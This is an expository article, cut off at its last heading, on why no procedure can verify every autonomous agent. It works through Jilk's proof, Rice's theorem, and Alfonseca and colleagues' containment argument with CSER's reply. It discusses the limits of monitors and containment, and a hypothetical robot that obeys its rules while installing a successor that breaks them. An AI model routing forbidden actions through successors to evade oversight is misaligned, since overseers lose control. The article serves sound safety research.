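# Limits to verifying and validating autonomous agents

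## Agents, rules and what can be computed

Engineers verify and validate a system before people rely on it. Verification shows that the system meets its written specification, and validation shows that meeting the specification gives the outcomes people want. Both are harder for an autonomous agent than for a pump or a calculator, because an agent picks its own actions in response to events that nobody can list in advance.

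In the 2010s, researchers concerned with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence named verification and validation as research priorities, and some wrote of "ensuring" or "proving" that a future system would be safe. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, objected to this language, arguing in part that no procedure can verify every agent. That claim rests on mathematics from the 1930s to the 1950s and is easy to misread without exact definitions of a few terms.

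### An agent and its rules

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision and control. They add that the boundary is blurred, since a robot may plan its own path towards a goal set by a remote controller. For mathematical purposes, Jilk adapts a simpler model from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in which an agent works in cycles. In each cycle, the agent puts out one action, chosen on the basis of everything it has perceived and done so far, and then takes in one perception. This definition includes systems without intelligence, such as thermostats.

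A robot that runs errands in an office might have actions such as rolling forward, picking up a parcel, pressing a green or red button on the wall, and waiting. Its perceptions are camera and microphone readings that software has turned into symbols. A history is the sequence of the robot's actions and perceptions so far, such as "wait, the bell rings, roll forward, a closed door, press green, an open door". The robot's program computes its policy, which is a function that maps each history to the next action. Two programs can differ in every line and still compute the same policy.

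In the formal model, a rule set (Jilk calls it a deontology) is a fixed division of all possible histories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Under the office's one rule for the robot, "never press the red button", a history is unacceptable if the robot presses the red button anywhere in it. A list of forbidden actions would not be enough, because whether an action is acceptable can depend on what happened before it. Under the rule "never press the red button unless someone has shouted 'fire'", the same press is acceptable after a shout of "fire" and unacceptable otherwise. The people who write the rule set must classify every history as acceptable or unacceptable, even those that are doubtful or merely unfortunate.

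### What a guarantee can be about

Verifying the robot against the red-button rule means showing that its policy never leads it to press the button, whatever it perceives. Validating the rule means asking whether following it gets the office what it wanted. Suppose the red button cuts the power to the server room, and the office wrote the rule to keep the servers running. A robot that never presses the button but unplugs the servers to make room for its own charger passes verification, but the rule fails validation because following it didn't keep the servers running. Jilk compares verification to judging conduct by rules for actions, and validation to judging it by consequences, a familiar division in ethics.

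A guarantee may also concern an agent's intentions, its actions, or the consequences of those actions, and writers on AI safety do not always distinguish the three. A robot's intention is a goal or plan that its decision-making software has selected. Its action is the command that the program finally sends to the motors. Jilk draws the outer edge of the agent there, because everything after that point, including the consequences, is physics. Suppose the planner selects "press the green button", but the vision software confuses the two buttons, so the program sends the arm to the red one, which shuts down the servers. The intention followed the rule, but the action broke it. If the command is correct but a worn joint slips, the arm may still hit the red button and shut down the servers, even though the intention and the action both followed the rule. A proof about the planner does not rule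 out either accident.

Regulators sometimes have reason to consider an agent's intention as well as its action. Fisher and colleagues give the example of two speeding cars, one with an incorrect belief about the speed limit and one whose software has judged that speeding briefly is the best way to avoid an accident. The two cases presumably call for different remedies, even though the action is the same.

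Watching a robot, even for a long time, may not settle whether it will always obey. Fisher and colleagues consider having certifiers build a model of a system from logs of its real executions and check the model against the requirements. They object that the certificate would cover only the observed runs, and not runs that are possible but have not happened yet. It would be better to have a checker that reads any robot's program and reports, before anyone switches the robot on, whether it will obey.

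### Decidable and confirmable questions

A question about programs is decidable if some procedure always stops with the correct yes-or-no answer. "Does this program have more than a thousand lines?" is decidable because a procedure can count the lines. A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs yes for every case that has the property and never outputs yes for a case that lacks it, though it may run forever on the rest.

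A checker can confirm that the robot disobeys the red-button rule by simulating its program on every perception sequence of length one for one second, then on every sequence of length up to two for two seconds, and so on. If some sequence leads the robot to press the button, the checker will eventually report it. Otherwise the checker runs forever, and the lack of a report never proves that the robot obeys.

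A property is decidable if both it and its negation are confirmable, because one can run the two confirmation procedures in parallel until either succeeds.

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose some procedure H always answered this correctly. Then a programmer could write a program Q that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p would stop when given its own text as input. Q then loops for ever if the answer is yes and stops at once if the answer is no. When Q is run on its own text, it loops if H answers that it stops, and stops if H answers that it doesn't. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists. Halting is still confirmable, since one can run the program and wait. Running for ever is not confirmable, because otherwise running the two confirmation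 procedures side by side would decide the halting problem.

Textbooks usually credit Alan Turing's 1936 paper with proving that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that the paper doesn't discuss halting or even use the word "halt", and that Turing designed his machines to run for ever. The familiar argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing did prove that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. Hamkins and Nenu regard the two problems as almost identical and think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit.

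Turing's version is easier to apply to the robot. Hamkins and Nenu prove it in the modern style, and their proof carries over if "print 0" is replaced with "press the red button". Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a robot program, given a certain input, will ever press the button. We could then build a robot that reads the text of a robot program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would press the button when given its own text. If the answer is no, the robot presses the button, and if the answer is yes, it shuts down without pressing. When this robot is given its own program, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so no such procedure can exist.

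Hamkins and Nenu point out that a checker can recognise when a program is stuck in an exactly repeating loop. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating themselves, which requires the unlimited memory that the theorem assumes. A deterministic machine with a fixed memory and no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so for such machines halting is decidable in principle. In practice, there can be too many states to check. A memory of a million two-way switches has 2^1,000,000 states, a number about 300,000 digits long.

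### Rice's theorem

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended undecidability from halting to practically every other question about a program's behaviour. For any property of the function that a program computes, if some programs have the property and others lack it, then no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

A "property of the function" is one that any two programs computing the same function either both have or both lack, however differently they are written. The function may have gaps, meaning inputs on which the program runs forever and gives no output. Rice worked with sets of numbers that programs list. The Open Logic Project's *Rice's Theorem*, part of a free logic textbook, gives the version for functions and includes "does it ever output an even number?" as an example.

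The proof turns a checker for any such property into a checker for halting:

1. Consider the function with gaps everywhere, which belongs to programs that never output anything. Assume it lacks the property. (If it has the property, work with the opposite property throughout.)
2. Pick some program g that has the property. There is one, by assumption.
3. To find out whether a program a stops when given its own text, write a new program t. On any input, t first runs a on a's own text and ignores the result, and then runs g on the input.
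4. If a stops, t computes the same function as g and so has the property. If a runs for ever, t never gets as far as g, outputs nothing, and lacks the property.
5. A checker for the property, applied to the text of t, would therefore reveal whether a stops. No procedure can do that for every a, so the checker does not exist.

Nobody has to run t at any point. Writing it down is enough.

A policy is a function from histories to actions, and "never presses the red button" is a property of the policy. Some robot programs have this property and others don't, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can correctly decide, for every robot program, whether it has the property.

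The theorem does not apply to properties of the program text. The Open Logic Project gives two examples, whether a program has more than 22 lines and whether it contains a "while" statement, and a procedure can decide either by reading the text. Such properties can be useful because a fact about the text sometimes settles a fact about behaviour. If the robot's programming language has no command that moves the arm to the red button, every program in that language obeys the rule. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about one given program. Rice remarked that there will of course be "special methods for particular functions", and Jilk likewise grants that a proof by hand may succeed for a particular agent. For example, if the robot's entire program is "wait, then wait again", a one-line proof is enough to verify it.

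### Sound, complete, safe and live

No checker can always finish and be right about every robot, so designers have to choose how theirs will fail. A sound checker never approves a robot that breaks the rules, while a complete checker approves every robot that follows them.

A checker could search the robot's program for the command "press red" and approve only programs that do not contain it. This checker is sound if the robot has no other way to press the button and cannot assemble the command while running. It is incomplete because it rejects a harmless program in which the command sits in a branch that the robot never reaches. A second checker could simulate the robot for an hour and approve the program if the robot does not press the button in that time. This checker is complete because a robot that never presses the button always passes, but it is unsound because a robot that first presses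 the button in the second hour also passes.

No checker for the red-button rule can be both sound and complete, even if it is allowed to run forever on programs it does not approve. Such a checker would eventually confirm that any obedient program obeys. Simulation can already confirm that a program disobeys, so running the two together would decide whether any given program obeys the rule, which is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

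A safety property requires that something never happens, so every violation shows in a finite record. The red-button rule is a safety property, because if the robot breaks it, there is a log that ends with the press. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, as in "Whenever the bell rings, the robot eventually comes." No finite record can refute this requirement. If the bell rang at nine and the robot has not come by noon, it may still come at one. A record of the robot coming every time does not establish the requirement either, because the bell can always ring again. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses a similar pair of requirements for programs that an AI assistant writes: the program must never open the safe, and every customer must eventually get an answer.

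"Safety" in this technical sense is narrower than the everyday word and sometimes differs from it. "Never water the plants" is a safety property, even though watering them would do little harm, while "eventually switch off the overheating heater" is a liveness property, even if the building could burn down without it. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The robot comes within ten minutes of the bell" is a safety property because a log can refute it by showing that eleven minutes passed without the robot coming. A robot that only ever waits obeys the red-button rule but never answers the bell, so a specification made up entirely of prohibitions is easy to meet and seldom what anyone wants.

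### All cases and one case

In the lecture notes *Notes on Effective Computability*, Keller (2006) warns students that words like "decidable" and "unsolvable" apply to families of tasks that one algorithm must handle uniformly, never to a single task with a yes-or-no answer. For example, whether one particular robot will ever press the red button has a yes-or-no answer, so one of the two trivial procedures "always answer yes" and "always answer no" is correct for that robot, even if nobody knows which.

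Verifying a single agent can still be very hard. Suppose a robot searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and waters the plants each time it finds a new pair. Hamkins and Nenu use a similar program that prints a digit for each pair. The robot will keep watering forever if there are infinitely many pairs, but otherwise it will stop watering after the last pair and continue searching. Verifying the requirement "always water the plants again eventually" therefore means settling whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which is an open question in number theory. The difficulty comes from the primes, so a proof that there are infinitely many pairs would verify this robot, but the halting problem would still be undecidable.

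## Jilk's argument that no procedure can verify every agent

Jilk applied Rice's theorem to agents in reply to a research agenda that grew out of a conference of AI researchers in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, organized the conference. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, Elon Musk then announced a $10 million donation to the institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute soon invited proposals for $6 million of it. More than 8,000 people signed the institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which includes the line "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

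*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which AI Magazine had already printed in December 2015, divides the work of making AI robust into four areas. Verification addresses the question "Did I build the system right?", and validity, the paper's word for validation, addresses "Did I build the right system?" Security concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control concerns whether people can still correct a system that turns out to be wrong once it is running.

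On their account, a verification theorem about an agent shows that its behaviour satisfies certain requirements if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. A verified agent can therefore still do harm, either because the assumptions are false or because the requirements are badly chosen. As an example of a bad requirement, they describe a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. It repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt, although its owner wanted a clean floor. Proof cannot prevent this kind of mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" against which to check the requirement.

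Russell and colleagues are inconsistent about how much certainty they expect. They want AI to be robust "in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed", and they introduce verification as the question of how to prove that a system has certain formal properties. A little later, they describe verification as methods that yield "high confidence". Jilk noticed that they soften their wording when they discuss validation, but thought they should have given up the language of certainty altogether.

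The institute's own grant programme paid for part of this criticism, according to Jilk's acknowledgements. *AI Researcher Seth Herd* (Kumar, 2016) lists Jilk as a collaborator on one of the programme's projects, a study of AI systems with motivations modelled on those of the brain. The recommended grant was $98,400. A version of Jilk's paper became a chapter of the 2018 collection *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*. Its abstract describes the contents as "some classic and novel arguments", which seems fair, since the underlying theorem is Rice's and Jilk added the model of agents and rules to which it applies.

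### The model

Jilk's agent model comes from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), which writes the history before cycle k as y₁x₁y₂x₂…yₖ₋₁xₖ₋₁, where each y is an action and each x a perception. The policy picks the action yₖ from this history before the perception xₖ arrives, so the choice cannot depend on the perception that results from it. One of the gaps in Jilk's proof depends on this order.

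H is the set of all possible histories, including the empty one before the first cycle. Suppose the office robot has three actions (wait, press green, press red) and two perceptions (quiet, bell). Then there are 6 histories of one cycle, 36 of two cycles, and about 60 million of ten. A rule set is a subset G of H that contains the acceptable histories. A description such as "all histories without a press of the red button" can define G for histories of every length, so G doesn't have to be written out as a list.

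Jilk calls a rule set viable if it meets two conditions:

- The agent always has an acceptable option. For every acceptable history and every perception that may come next, some action makes the longer history acceptable.
- The agent can go wrong. After some acceptable history, some action makes the longer history unacceptable.

A rule set that requires the robot both to press green and to wait whenever the bell has just rung is not viable, because the robot can perform only one action per cycle. A rule set that permits everything is also not viable, because no action can break it.

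Jilk calls a rule set consequence-independent if the verdict on an action never depends on the perception that follows it. The red-button rule meets this condition, but the rule "never press a button that turns out to set off the alarm" does not, because whether a press is acceptable depends on whether the alarm then goes off.

V is the set of policies that always choose acceptably. A policy belongs to V if, whenever the history is in G, it picks an action that keeps the history in G whatever the agent perceives next. The decision problem is to take the text of any agent's program and report correctly, in finite time, whether the agent's policy is in V. The rule set is fixed, so the checker's builders can design it for those rules alone.

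### The proof and its assumptions

Jilk's theorem is that no procedure solves this problem for a viable rule set. The proof has six steps:

1. An agent's program computes a function from histories to actions, possibly with gaps where the program runs forever without choosing.
2. Whether the agent belongs to V depends only on this function, and not on how somebody wrote the program.
3. A viable rule set always leaves an acceptable option, so some policy takes such an option every time and belongs to V.
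4. A viable rule set can also be broken, so some policy breaks it and does not belong to V.
5. Membership of V is therefore a property that some of these functions have and others lack.
6. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

The opening step can also cover agents that act at random, by treating the random numbers as another input. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) does this by defining the agent's behaviour as a function that takes a coded task and a supply of random numbers and returns the resulting history. Jilk's model can include randomness in the same way if a coin toss inside the robot counts as something the robot perceives.

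Unusual hardware is another possible exception. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that an intelligent machine is a physical device, and that an ordinary computer can in principle simulate any physical device, if only very slowly. The claim about simulation is a widely held thesis about physics, not a theorem. Quantum computers are consistent with it, since they may solve some problems much faster but cannot compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. If some agents could do more than any computer, verifying all agents would be at least as hard as before, but Rice's theorem might not apply to a checker with such powers. If Fox is right, no checker has them, and replacing the checker with a far more intelligent machine does not help.

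Rice's theorem covers the class of all programs, so the proof also requires that every program of the right form count as an agent. For a narrow enough class of agents, the question could be decidable. Hutter's model is not this narrow, because it includes a machine for every computable method of turning perceptions into actions cycle by cycle.

### Two gaps and their repairs

The step from "there is always an acceptable option" to "some policy belongs to V" fails in two kinds of case. The counterexamples and repairs given here are not in Jilk's paper, although one repair uses Jilk's notion of consequence-independence.

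Suppose that in every cycle the robot must call "heads" or "tails" and then sees the result of a coin toss. The office's rule is "guess every toss correctly". This rule set is viable because, for each acceptable history and each result that may come next, there is a call that matches the result and a call that doesn't. But the robot has to make its call before the toss. Whatever a policy calls in the first cycle, it breaks the rule if the coin lands the other way. No policy belongs to V, so the correct verdict on every robot is "no". A procedure that prints "no" without reading anything therefore solves the decision problem, which contradicts the theorem.

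Viability allows the acceptable action to depend on a perception that arrives only afterwards. Adding consequence-independence as an assumption fixes this problem. An action that is acceptable given one subsequent perception is then acceptable given all of them, so after every acceptable history the robot can safely take some action without knowing what comes next. This assumption restricts Jilk's argument little, since the model was meant for rules about actions, and Jilk treats outcomes separately. It would also be enough to make the weaker assumption that after every acceptable history at least one action is acceptable whatever follows. The rule "guess correctly or say nothing" satisfies this weaker assumption, because the robot can always say nothing.

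The other gap concerns computability. Rice's theorem is about the functions that programs compute, so some program must compute a policy that obeys the rules, and it is not enough for such a policy to exist. If all programs that run without input are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, one possible rule is "in cycle k, press green if program k eventually halts, and wait if it doesn't". Exactly one action is acceptable in each cycle, and later perceptions don't affect which one. The rule set is therefore viable and consequence-independent, and exactly one policy obeys it. No program can compute this policy, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Again every robot disobeys, so a procedure that always answers "no" is correct.

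In this example G is itself undecidable, because sorting histories into acceptable and unacceptable ones would require knowing which programs halt. If G is decidable as well as viable and consequence-independent, an obedient program does exist. In each cycle, it tests the possible actions one by one, using the decision procedure for G to check whether the history would remain acceptable, and performs the first action that passes. The test has to include some perception after the action, but any perception will do because G is consequence-independent. The search always succeeds because G is viable.

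With both assumptions, the proof shows that no procedure can decide for every agent whether it obeys a viable, consequence-independent and decidable rule set. One could instead assume only that at least one program obeys the rules and at least one doesn't, which is all Rice's theorem requires. An office that wants to check robots against a rule presumably believes that some robot could follow it. The gaps are thus flaws in the statement of the theorem, and they do not make a universal checker possible for rules that anyone would want to use.

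### A robot that always answers

A reader might still suspect that the theorem is really about crashes, because the usual proof of Rice's theorem relies on a program that may freeze before starting its own task. A frozen robot does not belong to V, because it has stopped choosing actions. This makes the theorem almost too easy to prove, since even if the office permitted every action, verifying all robots would still require finding out which ones eventually freeze.

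An engineer can easily remedy freezing by adding a timer that makes the robot wait whenever its program has not produced an action within a second. Rice's theorem does not directly cover agents with such deadlines. Fox points out that running time depends on how a program works, not on which function it computes, since a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. An example in which the robot always responds would therefore be useful.

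For any machine M that runs without input, one can build a robot that simulates the first k steps of M in cycle k. If M halts within those steps, the robot presses the red button. Otherwise it waits.

This robot acts in every cycle, because simulating k steps takes a finite time. If M halts at its fifth step, the robot waits in cycles 1 to 4 and presses the button in cycle 5. If M never halts, the robot waits forever. The robot therefore obeys the red-button rule exactly when M never halts. Someone with a checker that could verify every robot against this rule could find out whether any given M halts by writing the corresponding robot program, which is a mechanical task, and giving it to the checker without switching the robot on. No procedure can determine whether every M halts, so the checker cannot exist.

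The robot can also meet a deadline, because if it saves the state of the simulation at the end of each cycle, it has only one new step of M to carry out in the next. Pérez-Acle uses a similar example, a program with the instructions "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". That program can run without output while it works on the puzzle, whereas the robot has to spread the computation over its cycles and act in each one.

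The example also shows that assumptions about the environment, like those in Russell and colleagues' verification theorems, do not generally make the problem decidable. Because the robot ignores its perceptions, it will press the button if and only if M halts, even under the assumption that the bell rings at most twice a day or that nobody ever shouts "fire".

The question becomes decidable if every robot runs for a limited number of cycles and is certain to respond in each. Suppose the office will scrap every robot after 100 cycles. A checker can then run the program on every possible sequence of perceptions up to that length and look for a press. For the robot that simulates M, a single run of 100 cycles is enough. For a robot that reacts to what it perceives, two possible perceptions per cycle already give 2^100 sequences, or about 10^30, which is far too many to run.

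Real robots also have limited memory, and some people hope that this removes the problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a search can settle whether a safety property holds for one fixed finite system, but no procedure can settle in general whether a property holds for all finite systems. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

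Suppose the robot waits forever once the simulation of M has filled its memory. For any given amount of memory, a checker can in principle find out whether M halts before the memory is full. But the office may want to know whether the program is safe on whatever computer it buys in future. If M halts, it does so after using a finite amount of memory, so the program is safe on every computer exactly when M never halts. No general procedure can decide whether such programs are safe on every computer, because none can decide for every M whether it halts.

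The argument does not imply that ordinary robots resemble the one in the example. Nobody has a reason to build a robot that connects a halting problem to a red button, and a checker might do well on the robots people build.

### Rules about successors

So far the rules have been easy to apply, even where obedience was hard to verify. Jilk argues that rules stop being easy to apply once an agent can improve itself or create other agents. Suppose the office robot can install software on a second robot. The office would then want a rule such as "never install a program that would ever press the red button", because otherwise the first robot could obey its rules and still have the second robot press the button.

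In some histories, the robot installs a program t. Classifying such a history as acceptable or unacceptable requires knowing whether t would ever press the button. Because t might be the program that simulates M, no procedure can classify all such histories correctly. The rule set is therefore undecidable, even though the rule that defines it can be stated in one short sentence.

The theorem about verification still holds. The robot can obey the new rule by never installing anything, so an obedient program exists even though G is no longer decidable. But an inspector applying the rules might be unable to tell whether the robot had broken one, even with a complete record of what it did, including the full text of every program it installed.

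The office can make the rule decidable by making it stricter. It could forbid the robot to install anything, or allow only programs that people have approved. Jilk objects that such restrictions may also exclude behaviour we would otherwise consider good, most obviously the creation of good successors. The loss may be small for an office robot but large for a general artificial intelligence whose usefulness depends partly on improving itself.

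A less drastic rule would let the robot install any program that comes with a proof of its obedience. This rule is decidable because a proof can be checked line by line. It is sound if the proof system is sound, but it is incomplete because some obedient programs have no proof in the system. Another problem, which Russell and colleagues had already listed as open in their agenda, arises if the successor will also act on proofs in the same formal system. To show in advance that the successor's actions will be safe, the first robot would naturally argue that whatever the system proves is true. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency, let alone that everything it proves is true. Jilk knew of several proposed ways around this obstacle and judged that all of them limit what the agent or its successors can do.

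Gumbau Mezquita proved a related result about self-modification. An update here is a computable function that turns the text of any program into the text of its next version. If two programs behave alike, their next versions must also behave alike. The update must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a program that never outputs anything must count as unsafe both before and after the update. Under these conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status, meaning that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time, because whether a program keeps its status under the update depends only on the function it computes.

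Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that even if the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be. The paper's own example of an update is a counterexample. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update makes any program run forever on all inputs except 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe next version, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict that the next one will not be.

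For other updates the conclusion is true. For example, a robot might do nothing but wait while storing a description of a machine M, and an update might replace its program with one that simulates M and presses the red button if M halts. The current version is obedient whatever M is, but the next version is obedient if and only if M never halts. This supports Jilk's claim about successors, since verifying the current agent may not make it any easier to verify the next one.

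Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in adding that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification. If updates can rewrite how the robot plans its routes but cannot alter a mechanical guard that keeps its arm away from the red button, the robot will still obey the rule after every update, even though its behaviour may change each time. The theorem does not apply to such updates, because none of them makes an obedient robot disobedient.

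### What the theorem leaves open

Jilk's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular agents, or a gate that checks each action as the agent proposes it. Jilk discusses such a gate under the name "computational superego". Its rules must be decidable, but it does not have to predict the agent's future actions.

Recent writers on AI agent governance still rely on the same argument, and they do not always keep to these limits. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to requirements such as "This agent stays within its refund limit", and correctly concludes that no analysis of behaviour can be sound, complete and decidable for arbitrary programs. But a company can enforce a refund limit without analysing arbitrary programs, by having the payment system reject any refund that would take the agent over the limit. The requirement then holds whatever the agent's program is, provided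 that every refund goes through that system.

*The Two Boundaries* (2026) draws several consequences from the theorem, some better founded than others. One is that no tool can determine, from the code of an arbitrary program, whether it will violate a given policy. This is Rice's theorem, as long as the policy concerns what the program does. Another is that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether a program's next action will violate the policy, unless the monitor restricts the programs it monitors. This is true if the monitor has to predict the action. But if the program must submit the action for approval, the monitor only has to compare it with the rules, which it can do whenever the rules are decidable.

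*The Two Boundaries* also extends the result to content filters, claiming that no filter can determine whether an arbitrary output violates a constraint on meaning. Rice's theorem doesn't support this, because it concerns the functions that programs compute, and an output is a finite text. Filters may well fail because meaning is vague or because people disguise harmful requests, but those are different problems that need different evidence. The exception is an output that is itself a program, which raises the same difficulty as successors do.

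The paper argues that a framework attempts what Rice proved impossible if it gives agents a general-purpose programming language and then tries to govern them by analysing their programs. Whether this is true depends on what the framework promises, because Rice's theorem allows an analysis that is sound but incomplete. The practical question is how many useful programs such an analysis would reject.

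Jilk also criticizes these other routes and questions what verification could achieve even if it succeeded. Jilk argues that proofs by hand are extremely laborious and that every software revision requires a new one. Rules about actions cannot guarantee good outcomes, because deriving the right rules from those outcomes would require a complete model of the world. Layered architectures, in which a logical decision-maker sits on top of ordinary software for perception and movement, permit proofs about the agent's intentions but not about its actions. Jilk concludes that people working on the safety of general artificial intelligence should stop using the language of certainty.

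## The program that does harm only if another program halts

In the same year as Jilk's paper, the preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) used the halting problem to argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. The journal version (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) received a lot of press attention. *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from one co-author's institute, IMDEA Networks, reported that it "would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". The paper's theorem is narrower. It concerns a checker that reads a program and a description of the world and predicts whether running the program would hurt anyone.

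### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a computer that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts according to the output. Containing the machine means stopping it from acting when it would harm people and letting it act otherwise. They split this task into two functions: Harm(R, D) determines whether running R on D would harm humans, and Control(R, D) uses that result to block or allow the run. All the difficulty is in computing Harm. The journal version makes the rest of the task as easy as possible by assuming that people can confine the machine perfectly while experts decide whether to let it out.

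The proof uses a program called HaltHarm. Its input is a pair consisting of another program T and an input I for T. It first runs T on I, and then runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. Running T harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If T halts on I, HaltHarm reaches its second instruction and does harm.
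2. If T runs forever on I, HaltHarm never reaches the second instruction and does no harm.
3. Suppose some procedure computes Harm correctly for every program and every input.
4. To find out whether T halts on I, ask this procedure whether HaltHarm does harm when its input is the pair (T, I).
5. The answer is yes exactly when T halts on I. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

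A checker can sometimes see from a program's text that it contains no harmful instruction. Alfonseca and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that any solution would have to simulate R in isolation to see what it does, but their proof doesn't depend on that claim.

Jilk's proof relies on Rice's theorem, which covers only properties of the function that a program computes. The direct proof here covers only harm, but it works even if harm depends on something other than that function. For example, a program might injure someone by overheating its processor without changing its output. Rice's theorem does not apply to overheating, but HarmHumans can be a routine that overheats the processor. The direct proof needs only one harmful routine and a harmless way of running T. The assumption that T runs harmlessly is an idealization, since a computation that used a country's electricity for a century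 would hurt people whether or not it halted.

The two proofs also concern different questions. Jilk's checker has to determine whether an agent obeys its rules whatever it perceives, whereas Harm is about a single run on a single input. HaltHarm is one fixed program, and only its input varies, so even a checker designed for one known program may be unable to predict all of that program's runs. But an inspector deciding whether to switch HaltHarm on knows that it does harm whenever T halts at once, and can reject it without predicting any other run.

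### From all programs to a superintelligent machine

The theorem is about a checker for all programs, but a superintelligent machine would run only one, R. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two by assuming that, because R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate any program on any input, and its language must contain an instruction that harms humans. They conclude that no procedure can solve the containment problem.

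This assumption is too weak for the conclusion. An office robot could run any program people give it in a sealed part of its memory, yet wait in every cycle whatever happens there. It can simulate every program, and its programming language includes the harmful command "press red", but it never presses the button because its own program never uses that command. For the question to be undecidable, the machine's harmful action must also depend on the simulation, as HaltHarm's does. More exactly, for every T and I there would have to be a state of the world, computable from T and I, in which the machine does harm if and only if T halts on I.

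A superintelligent machine might meet this stronger condition, but its intelligence does not determine whether it would. If it carried out every instruction, somebody could tell it to run T and hurt people once T finished. If it refused all such instructions, this way of reducing the halting problem to its behaviour would fail.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar step, arguing from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. At least one question about such a system is undecidable. For the robot with the sealed memory, one is whether the program inside will ever finish, but it doesn't follow that whether the robot will do harm is undecidable too.

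Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with busy beavers, which are very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting. The five-state record-holder writes 4,098 symbols and takes 47,176,870 steps. When their paper appeared, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. They thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder to inspect. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled whether each of the remaining five-state machines halts, using a computer-checked proof. This was possible despite undecidability, which, as Alfonseca and colleagues point out, rules out only a single algorithm for machines of every size. The example still gives some support to their pessimism, since the six-state record-holder at the time of their paper ran for more than 10^36534 steps.

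Unlike the preprint, the journal version concedes that approximate solutions may exist, and that in the best case people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a sound checker errs only by rejecting harmless programs, so the theorem doesn't make even a small rate of false approvals unavoidable.

### Why engineers can build calculators

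Whether a program adds two numbers correctly is undecidable in the same sense as whether it harms nobody. Consider a program that takes two whole numbers a and b and simulates a machine M for a steps. If M has halted by then, the program returns a + b − 1; otherwise it returns a + b. The program adds correctly for all inputs exactly when M never halts, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it adds correctly. Engineers nevertheless build calculators that people trust. They write one program so that they can understand why it adds, and they check that program rather than sorting arbitrary programs into those that add and those that don't.

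The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge makes this objection to Alfonseca and colleagues in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. It takes deliberate effort to write a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle, and developers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that being able to carry out any program doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for the programs they do carry out.

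The objection refutes the claim that computability theory makes safe superintelligence impossible. It is less reassuring about the agents people actually build. The engineer in the example understands the adder because they wrote it. Developers of the most capable current agents train neural networks with billions of numerical parameters, and do not choose those parameters so that someone can check the result. CSER concedes that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

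Alfonseca and colleagues respond to the calculator argument that formal verification works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as those used in train scheduling, and that a machine restricted in this way could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This prediction about engineering may be right, but their theorem provides no evidence for it. A trained network is much more restricted than an arbitrary program. It performs a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so a single pass through it cannot contain the kind of computation HaltHarm relies on, one that may never end.

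### Agents built to halt

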